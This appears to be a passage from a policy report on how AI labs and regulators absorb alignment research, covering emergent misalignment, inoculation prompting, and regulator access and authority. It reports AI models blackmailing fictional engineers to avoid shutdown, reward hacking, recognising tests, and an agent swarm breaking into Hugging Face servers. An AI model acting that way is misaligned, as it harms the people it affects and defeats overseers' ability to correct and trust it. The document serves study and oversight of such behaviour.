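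To find out why fine-tuning on wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, which they compared before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features that had increased most, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most important one the "toxic persona" because it was active in text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on wrong answers brings out a character who would give such answers, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

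OpenAI's researchers ended up more optimistic about sparse autoencoders than Google DeepMind's team. The two groups tried different tasks, so both may have been right. A lab without interpretability researchers could not have told which group's experience applied to its own problem.

Several of OpenAI's results could be useful in ordinary training. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad data became misaligned once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature rose when only 5% was bad, before the behavioural tests detected anything, so it might serve as an early warning. The damage seemed easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues advised developers to prioritise checking the data they use near the end of training.

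The follow-up is strong evidence that OpenAI recognised and assimilated the finding. But OpenAI's advice was for developers in general, and the paper alone does not establish that the company changed how it trains its products. Its researchers had access to a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and could apply reinforcement learning to a reasoning model and examine GPT-4o's internal activity. Outsiders had none of these advantages, but Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, reproduced the effect in open models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, small enough for a modest university budget.

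### From the finding to Anthropic's training

The best evidence of direct use comes from Anthropic. Its researchers studied reward hacking, the shortcut-taking that Google penalised in its faulty training run. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, they showed that reward hacking that arises naturally in training can make a model misaligned more broadly, and that a technique called inoculation prompting can prevent this.

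Inoculation prompting changes the instructions a model sees during training. If a model might learn to cheat on programming tests, for example, the developer adds a sentence saying that cheating is acceptable on this task. The model can still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer implies that it is the kind of assistant that goes against its developer's wishes. The developer removes the sentence after training. Adding a sentence takes much less work than correcting a grader that rewards cheating, especially when nobody has noticed the cheating yet.

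Several groups developed the technique at about the same time. In its own post, Anthropic credits Tan and colleagues with naming it and showing that it can prevent emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and colleagues with applying it during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may struggle to pick a good prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

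Dubiński and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. Research that began outside the company in February had therefore changed a training method before the end of the year. It is less clear how much credit the original finding deserves, because Anthropic already had its own reasons to worry about reward hacking and also had closely related knowledge. Betley and colleagues had adapted their code examples from a 2024 dataset by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, and others.

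Another change to Anthropic's training is easy to confuse with this one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how the company dealt with models that sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They considered whether this behaviour had spread from another part of training, as in emergent misalignment, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so Claude had little experience of behaving well when it could take actions of its own.

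Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. They then achieved the same improvement with a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader test of alignment.

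Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly by training it directly on the test scenarios. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A less experienced lab could easily choose the same remedy, see an excellent score and miss this drawback.

### The repairs were less complete than they looked

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three worked on the usual questions, but some of the misalignment returned when the questions resembled the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

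In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o again looked safe on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as Python code. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

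OpenAI needed only about 120 good examples to repair its model enough to pass the standard questions, but passing them may not mean that the problem has gone. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code could still misbehave in response to coding cues after 10,000 further examples of helpful, harmless conversation.

Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. The sentence that prevents misalignment in normal use can also trigger it, as can harmless sentences of a similar form, or even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model learned from examples it had written itself or from examples that included reasoning. Both conditions are probably closer to Anthropic's real training. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments were small and artificial, and they still consider the remedies potentially useful.

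A lab that had adopted one of these remedies in 2025 therefore needed to learn in 2026 to add tests whose questions resemble the suspicious parts of its training data. It can add such tests only if it knows which parts are suspicious. Reading the literature once would not have been enough, and a company that relied on a consultant in 2025 might not have heard about the problem.

### What silence says about the other labs

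DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have published little or no safety research, have particular reason to follow work on emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of the 12 open models tested. The problem was concentrated in very large models from the DeepSeek family and Alibaba's Qwen family. Larger models were generally worse, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. The exact size at which the problem appears is uncertain, since Turner and colleagues found misalignment in 40% of the answers from some models with only 14 billion parameters.

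The study also found a remedy that requires few resources. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance. Developers who cannot save intermediate versions of a model can train it more slowly instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. These remedies may also leave conditional misalignment behind, which an ordinary test would not detect.

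Public documents reveal little about whether the other companies use any of this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes the model's training as a first stage on public, purchased and internal data, some targeted training to improve its knowledge, and then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This description is too general to show whether xAI knows about emergent misalignment or screens its datasets for signs of it.

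Meta seems to have absorbed more alignment research than its nine publications suggest. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes tests for reward hacking, scheming and evaluation awareness, all subjects of recent alignment research. Future of Life Institute reviewers also noted that Meta had begun to engage with frontier risks. This is evidence that a company can adopt alignment tests before it publishes much alignment research, but not that Meta has dealt with emergent misalignment in particular.

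Z.ai's answers to the institute's survey are a more ambiguous sign. The company agreed that developers should be careful about training on a model's written reasoning, advice that several larger labs supported and then accidentally failed to follow. But the institute's entry for OpenAI contains almost the same sentence word for word, so both companies probably chose it from a list of ready-made options. Z.ai also said it logs and analyses all internal use of its models for abnormal behaviour, which is a more substantial claim because it describes something the company does.

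The less likely a company is to disclose that it has used a finding, the less we can conclude from its silence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that two labs each have a 50% chance of having used a finding. The first publishes a lot and would mention using it 70% of the time. The second publishes little and would mention using it only 10% of the time. If both are silent, the chance that the first lab has used the finding falls to 23%, but the chance for the second falls only to 47%. DeepSeek and xAI are clearly more like the second lab, so their silence on emergent misalignment is weak evidence that they haven't used the finding.

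Even well-staffed labs leave important things out of their reports. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examined how companies address the possibility of misalignment spreading between copies of a model while people are using it. It found gaps in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 and xAI's on Grok 4.1. Meta's report did not mention this kind of spread. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed it well, in Redwood Research's view, but did not fully account for it in the overall risk assessment.

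When a company releases its models' weights, outsiders can test the models directly rather than rely on reports. They could ask a DeepSeek or Qwen model the kinds of questions that revealed conditional misalignment, and DeepSeek's checkpoints might show when a problem first appeared. Finding misalignment would be good evidence that the company had missed the problem or failed to fix it. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because the training data may never have contained anything that could cause misalignment.

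### Could uneven uptake do harm?

Some people worry that alignment research could make AI more dangerous if only careful labs use it. Each new finding gives those labs another test to run or safeguard to build, while reckless labs ignore it and release their models sooner. More capable models attract more investment and help build their successors, so a small lead grows into a large one. Eventually the companies that take the fewest precautions have the most powerful models. If this is right, money for AI safety would do more good if spent on lobbying for rules that bind every company than on further technical research.

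The argument holds only if adoption is uneven and careful labs stay cautious when their competitors don't. The index and the emergent misalignment case both suggest that adoption is uneven, although they partly reflect which companies publish the most. The evidence on caution points against the argument. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds, in some cases making their decision depend on what competitors do. Careful labs may become less cautious to keep up when caution puts them at a disadvantage. That would be bad for safety, but it would not put the most reckless company in the lead.

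Caution has to slow a lab down noticeably for the argument to work. Suppose two labs each need 26 weeks to build a new model, and the careful one adds two weeks of safety work every time. After four models it is eight weeks behind, about 31% of the time it takes to build another. If each model also helps its makers build the next one 10% faster, the delay is still eight weeks, but the other lab can now build a new model in about 17 weeks, so the delay is 47% of the time it needs. Even a modest delay could therefore become important if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

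The methods in the emergent misalignment case take much less time than that. Inoculation prompting adds text to training prompts, Anthropic's most efficient dataset was small, and stopping training early saves computing time. If the careful lab needed two extra days for each model instead of two weeks, it would be about 7% of a model behind by the end of the same period. A pause of several months would set it back much more. The argument is therefore much stronger against research that calls for long delays than against alignment research in general.

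The careful labs have not fallen behind so far, though it is plausible that an early lead will grow. Anthropic received the highest score in the index and also built Claude Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws the institute calls unprecedented. This doesn't prove that caution is good for business, because success may have given Anthropic the money to be careful. But it suggests that a lab can spend on safety and stay at the front, at least at the present level of spending.

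A reckless lab seems clearly more dangerous than a careful one with equally capable models, but in practice their models are rarely equal. A company with three safety researchers and a weaker model may pose less risk than one with a hundred and a model that can break into most computer systems. A lab can also be careful by the standards of its industry and still take enormous risks. Several of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself.

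The main reply to the argument is that methods spread without regulation if they are useful or inexpensive to adopt. Training on human feedback is a good precedent. It grew partly out of alignment research, and companies adopted it widely because it makes models more helpful. Even xAI, which has hardly any visible safety research, lists reinforcement learning on human reward signals among its methods. Companies should have a similar incentive to address emergent misalignment, since few customers want a programming assistant that gives harmful advice, such as to rob a bank.

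But being easy to implement is not enough for a technique to spread if organisations with little research of their own absorb only a small share of what others publish, as in the earlier worked example. Inoculation prompting involves telling a model that cheating is allowed, which is easy for an engineer who has read about the technique but would seem odd to one who hasn't.

Commercial incentives are also much weaker for problems that customers rarely see. A company will quickly fix a model that insults its users, but it gains little in the short term from discovering that a model misbehaves only when a prompt resembles some forgotten part of its training data, and it may even prefer not to look. Competition will probably spread easy fixes that make a model look safe faster than the tests that show whether those fixes worked. A regulator that wanted labs to adopt findings more evenly could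 therefore require the tests and leave most of the training methods to the companies.

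## Telling a lack of expertise from a lack of access, authority or will

A regulator could require such tests only if it had the legal power to do so and its leaders wanted to use that power, and hiring experts would supply neither. This is the most serious problem for premise 4, which was that so much alignment research is of no direct use to the organisations it is meant for because they have too little expertise. A ministry may well have nobody who can read an alignment paper, but if it also has no say over AI companies, hiring specialists who can read it would change nothing.

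### Four conditions and a test for each

To use a finding directly, an organisation needs access, expertise, authority and will. We can test for each by asking whether the decision would change if the organisation gained only that one.

| Condition | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff can get the finding and whatever they need to apply it, such as a model or a company's test records | Would the same staff decide differently if somebody gave them the model or the records? |
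| Expertise | Staff can see that the finding matters, judge whether it is sound and work out what to do about it | Would the decision change if a trusted specialist explained the finding and its consequences? |
| Authority | The organisation has the legal or managerial power to make the decision | Would the decision change if a law or a senior manager gave the organisation that power? |
| Will | The people who hold the power want to use it, given the cost | Would different leaders, or the same leaders facing a lower cost, decide differently? |

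Absorptive capacity spans more than one row. Applying a finding takes expertise, which here includes knowledge of the organisation's own procedures, and permission to change those procedures.

Suppose a regulator accepts a developer's old safety test even though the invented paper on suppressing a model's test signal has cast doubt on it. If officials didn't realize the paper applied to the test, a memo from a specialist might change the decision. If they did realize it but the law doesn't let them demand a new experiment, the memo would make no difference. If the law does let them but the minister doesn't want a quarrel with the company, neither the memo nor a new law would help.

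The test can mislead when an organisation lacks two conditions at once. For a ministry with no experts and no legal powers, the answer is "no" for both expertise and authority, which could suggest that neither matters. The ministry needs both, so one also has to try the conditions in pairs.

The best available evidence for whether an organisation lacked expertise, access, authority or will comes from times when it gained or lost one of them while the others stayed roughly the same.

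### Cyber defenders without Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the civilian side of American cyber defence, was not among the more than 40 companies and organisations with access. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model, and CAISI, the separate AI testing centre, was reportedly testing it. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, so the agency knew roughly what the model could do.

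Politics made access harder. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a week later Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that agencies across the government were clamouring for Mythos while the Pentagon fought the company in court. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) quoted a source saying many agencies' technology chiefs "are arbitrarily blocked". The complaints were mostly about the White House's cyber office, although another source said it had sometimes lobbied for wider access.

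According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA received full access to Mythos around 10 June but still had no clear guidance from the White House. By 6 July, three people had told Reuters that the agency was using Mythos to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). CISA could hardly have rebuilt its technical staff in under four weeks, so a lack of access had probably held it back.

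This is about as close to a clean test as public evidence gets, but CISA may have gained some authority at about the same time as it gained the model. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave CISA, the Treasury and the NSA joint responsibility for a classified process to assess models' cyber abilities. It is also unclear whether CISA has fixed any of the flaws it found. One of Nextgov/FCW's sources warned that, even with access, agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide how to respond.

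Mythos is also a tool rather than an alignment finding. CISA's staff already knew how to deal with software bugs, and the model gave them more to deal with. An agency that gained access to a model to check whether it behaves differently in tests might have nobody who knew how to begin. The case is good evidence that access can be the missing condition, but an alignment finding would probably require more expertise than the case suggests.

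Expertise does not guarantee access either. The NSA has some of the most capable cyber specialists in the American government, yet DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to a newer model in late June.

### A testing centre without authority

CAISI is an example of expertise without authority. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

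CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls and the model went offline. Although CAISI is part of that department, Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Several advisers and business leaders with influence over the president were competing to decide the matter. A few more specialists at CAISI would not have made much difference, but a rule requiring officials to consider its results might have.

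UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for some of their recent models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Authority, if it includes this kind of influence, can come from contacts and a record of useful work as well as from statute. But UK AISI also has far more money and staff, so the comparison doesn't show how much the contacts alone matter.

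In June 2026, CAISSI lost control over who could learn from its work. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the new executive order into practice, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the time, there were worries that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave another group work that CAISSI was already doing.

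Senator Ted Budd asked the White House later that month to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He noted that the executive order let the NSA's director decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help companies and outside researchers understand new models, and cited CAISI's work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, according to ABC News.

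There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped to plan an attack could help an attacker. This applies much less to a finding that a model behaves better when it detects a test, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of result the centre is holding back. The pause did not reduce CAISSI's own expertise or access, but it reduced access for everyone who had relied on its reports. Organisations with few experts probably lost the most, since they are the least able to repeat the tests.

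### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI clearly did not lack expertise, because Korbak and Balesni were joint first authors of the 2025 paper that warned against training models on their written reasoning.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had done.

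The researchers gave a different account, partly in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

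If the researchers are right, OpenAI lacked the will to let its experts act on what they knew, whereas OpenAI's account is that it enforced a confidentiality rule that would have applied to anyone. The public facts don't settle which account is right. It would help to know what the researchers sent, what the policies said, and how OpenAI had treated employees who shared similar details about less awkward subjects. Neither side identifies an alignment finding that the company refused to use, so the dispute is only weak evidence about direct use.

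The dismissals could affect how well OpenAI learns from outsiders. Staff who talk to evaluators and other companies are gatekeepers in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, and OpenAI lost at least two of them. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably tell an outside evaluator less, and learn less in return. OpenAI could keep nearly all its safety staff and still absorb less outside research.

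### Two agencies in numbers

A simple model shows why the same investment in expertise can help one organisation much more than another. Suppose each condition has some chance of holding for a given finding, and that the conditions are independent. Then:

chance of direct use = access × expertise × authority × will

Agency A, which is invented, has strong legal powers but few experts and little information from companies. Its scores are 0.3 for access, 0.4 for expertise, 0.9 for authority and 0.7 for will, which multiply to give a chance of about 0.08 that it uses a finding. Agency B is an expert testing centre that few people have to obey. Its scores, in the same order, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, which give a chance of about 0.05.

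| What changes | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Access rises to 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expertise rises to 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Authority rises to 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Will rises to 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

If Agency A raises its expertise from 0.4 to 0.8, its chance of using a finding doubles to 0.15. At Agency B, even perfect expertise would add barely 0.01 to that chance. Someone who knew only that both agencies did not use more than 90% of the relevant findings might recommend the same hiring programme for both, which would waste nearly all of the money spent at Agency B.

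Agency A's best investment also depends on costs. Doubling its access, from 0.3 to 0.6, would help exactly as much as doubling its expertise. A legal right to see companies' test records might cost much less than hiring twice as many specialists, or it might take years to pass. With either improvement alone, the agency would still fail to use about 85% of the findings.

### Where multiplication misleads

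The formula assumes that the conditions are independent. Suppose that, out of 100 findings, an agency understands 50 and has the access it needs for 50. If the two are independent, it will have both for about 25. But if its staff learned the subject by working with the models they had access to, it may have both for the same 50. If its specialists all study published work on small open models while its access covers only closed commercial ones, it may have both for none.

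Expertise can also improve the other conditions over time. A company may share more with officials who ask precise questions and can protect what they receive. Experts can show leaders what is at stake, which may give them a reason to act or to ask for new powers. Suppose Agency A raises its expertise to 0.8, and its access also rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and its will from 0.7 to 0.8 as a result. Its chance of using a finding then reaches 0.26, more than three times the original. If perfect expertise helped Agency B double its authority to 0.2, its chance would rise to 0.13. The simple model leaves out most of the benefit in both cases.

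The reverse also happened at CISA, where a lack of political will reduced the agency's expertise. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traced the agency's decline to the president's anger at a former director who had called the 2020 election secure. CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce after the start of 2025 and never replaced its chief AI officer. The lack of will and the loss of expertise both seem to have reduced its influence. One industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game" when officials discussed Mythos.

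By May, CISA had a real shortage of experts. But hiring alone may not fix it for long, because the leaders who cut the staff could do so again. The agency planned to recruit more than 300 people for critical roles while the president's budget proposed to remove as many as 766. The cuts also may not explain all of CISA's problems, since some experts had doubted its effectiveness before the cuts began.

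Collin Burns, a respected researcher, brought useful experience from Anthropic when he became director of CAISI in April. Transformer reported that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

An organisation's experts can make its leaders less willing to act, for example if the experts' results keep embarrassing them. So the test in the first table is best for finding what is holding up a decision now. Whether expertise is worth building depends on how it affects access, authority and will over several years, and there is little systematic evidence about that.

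### Capture and dependence on company information

A regulator with too few experts can look much like one that serves the industry it oversees. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes regulatory capture as the process by which private interests steer public decisions towards their own goals. Capture can work through money and the prospect of jobs, or more subtly, when officials come to identify with the companies' staff.

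Suppose two officials approve an AI company's safety report that lacks an important control experiment. One doesn't notice the gap, and the other ignores it because he hopes to work for the company. An independent specialist who pointed out the gap would probably change the first official's decision but not the second's. A regulator that only lacks expertise should also err in both directions, sometimes accepting a weak test and sometimes demanding a useless one, while a captured regulator's errors should mostly favour the industry.

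Real cases are harder to sort. This report earlier used the Boeing 737 crashes to illustrate a regulator whose engineers did not fully understand the software's risks. Von Knebel uses them to illustrate capture, because Boeing had successfully lobbied to certify much of its own work. Both explanations may be right. An agency that lets a company check itself has less need for engineers who could do the checking, and once they have gone, it has little choice but to trust the company.

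A well-informed body can also face accusations of serving industry. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of them ethicists, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and on the surveillance of citizens. It presumably understood the proposals, so more technical training would not have led it to keep them.

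Officials' limited expertise helps companies most through information capture, in which a company overwhelms officials with complex material or shows them only the evidence that suits it. This can happen even if no official is corrupt or friendly to the company. Von Knebel argues that regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee when they can neither evaluate claims independently nor turn to other experts.

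A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model has a real fault, and its developer runs five versions of a test, each with an independent 60% chance of detecting it. At least one version will miss the fault 92% of the time, so a regulator that accepts whichever result the developer chooses to submit will usually see a reassuring one. If the regulator asks for all five results, it will see at least one warning 99% of the time. But an official has to know that several versions exist before asking for them, and then has to judge whether the developer's explanation for a bad result is sound.

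Understaffed regulators are also less able to check claims themselves. The six specialists in the earlier example had no time left for experiments, so they would have had to rely on the companies to investigate any suspicious claim.

The Mythos episode is a milder example of dependence. When the White House gave agencies' technology chiefs little guidance, Anthropic briefed them itself in early May, and several of them asked other companies for help. Anthropic was explaining the importance of a product it also wanted agencies to use, though there is no sign that it misled anyone, and its briefings may have been the best information available. IFP found that the briefings policymakers receive on frontier AI tend to be infrequent, general and sanitised, because the government has too few experts to prepare better ones.

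Experts make this kind of dependence less likely because they know what to ask for. They give less protection against the other kinds of capture, particularly if a regulator hires most of them from the companies it oversees. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office. He also mentions studies suggesting that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, so the prospect of an industry job could also encourage officials to become competent and independent.

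### Closeness to political leaders

Political leaders can also influence an expert institute. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, two former officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

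The second view deserves serious consideration because CAISI's main problem seems to be that it has expertise but little authority. People close to the president made the important decisions about Mythos, and the centre was mostly outside that group. Direct contact with the White House could bring its results to those people in time to affect their decisions. The British institute has close links to political leaders, which seem to have increased its influence.

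But the White House had already removed one of the centre's directors and stopped its public reports. An informal reporting line lets political staff see a finding early without obliging them to act on it, and while the centre is not publishing, outsiders can't check whether somebody changed the finding. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would make the centre harder to sideline by writing its role into law. Requiring the centre to publish results that pose no security risk would be another useful protection.

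If closeness to political leaders raised Agency B's authority from 0.1 to 0.4, its chance of using a finding would rise from 0.05 to 0.20. Even if those leaders suppressed half of the findings that would otherwise have led to action, the chance would still be 0.10, twice what it was before. That increase favors accepting the arrangement, but the leaders would not choose which findings to suppress at random. They would probably suppress most of the findings that a popular model was unsafe, which are the ones governments most need an independent institute to report.

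## Whether expertise can be borrowed, bought or made less necessary

A regulator may have the legal power and political backing to act on alignment findings and lack only people who understand them. Besides hiring such people, it could consult outside experts, pay an evaluator, run tests that others wrote, or ask an AI system to read the research. If one of these alternatives worked well enough, premise 2 would be too strong, because the organisation would no longer need to have the knowledge itself.

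Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity, because part of it is knowledge of the firm itself. They added that this knowledge and technical knowledge must exist to some degree "in the same minds", so pairing a consultant who knows the science with a manager who knows the firm doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Advisers who can raise an alarm

The EU AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel also supports national authorities. The office has also filled its vacancy for a lead scientific adviser by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who will help with model testing and evaluation.

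Besides answering questions, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model should fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers to demand information and evaluate the model.

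An alert from the panel could partly make up for the office's failure to recognise an important finding. If a panel member read the invented paper on suppressing a model's test signal and saw that it undermined a common test, the office would hear about the problem even if none of its staff had noticed it. But the panel member would also need to know which companies still rely on that test, and much of this information is in confidential documents. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company, but it must already suspect something to justify the request.

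Outside advisers cost little compared with permanent staff, but they have other jobs. If each of the 60 experts gave 10 days a year, the panel would have 600 working days, about as many as three full-time officials. With the invented workloads used earlier for the AI Office, reading the safety reports for 60 models would take all of that time. The panel is therefore better suited to occasional warnings than to routine supervision. Even a good warning could fail if the official who received it couldn't tell how urgent it was.

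### What it takes to judge a lab's safety claims

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them. It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

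The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to nearly 60 pages before its appendix and makes eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

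To judge this argument, a reader must understand each claim and also know how far the claims depend on each other. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four others, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its actual training methods and its alignment tests. It rates unnoticed misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground, but as "very unlikely" overall. That could be reasonable, because several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one. If the four were independent and each cut the odds to a third of their previous value, all four would cut them to one eighty-first. But if all four depended on the same tests, and models could recognise those tests, the combined evidence might be hardly better than one reason.

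Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often and have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. An official therefore has to work out how much of the argument would still hold if either were true.

The nonprofit evaluator METR assessed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their assessment as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After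 seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that reassurance may not apply to its successor. An official who checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have learned that it did, but missed this limitation. A regulator that understood it would ask for a new assessment before the next big increase in capabilities, and ask what Anthropic planned to rely on for safety then.

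Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

METR brings a lot of earlier work to such reviews. To assess a different Anthropic report in March, METR (2026) used outside research, its own measurements of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, and preliminary results from tests it had not released. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its view that the risk was very low. A ministry that has just hired its first machine-learning specialist couldn't do this work soon, but it could read the result.

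### Evaluators inside the labs

METR's access has since grown. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company wanted to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

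Outsiders do not always learn more when they are given more access. On 5 November, METR published two assessments of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

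METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. A government reader therefore has to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which gives readers some idea of how much is missing.

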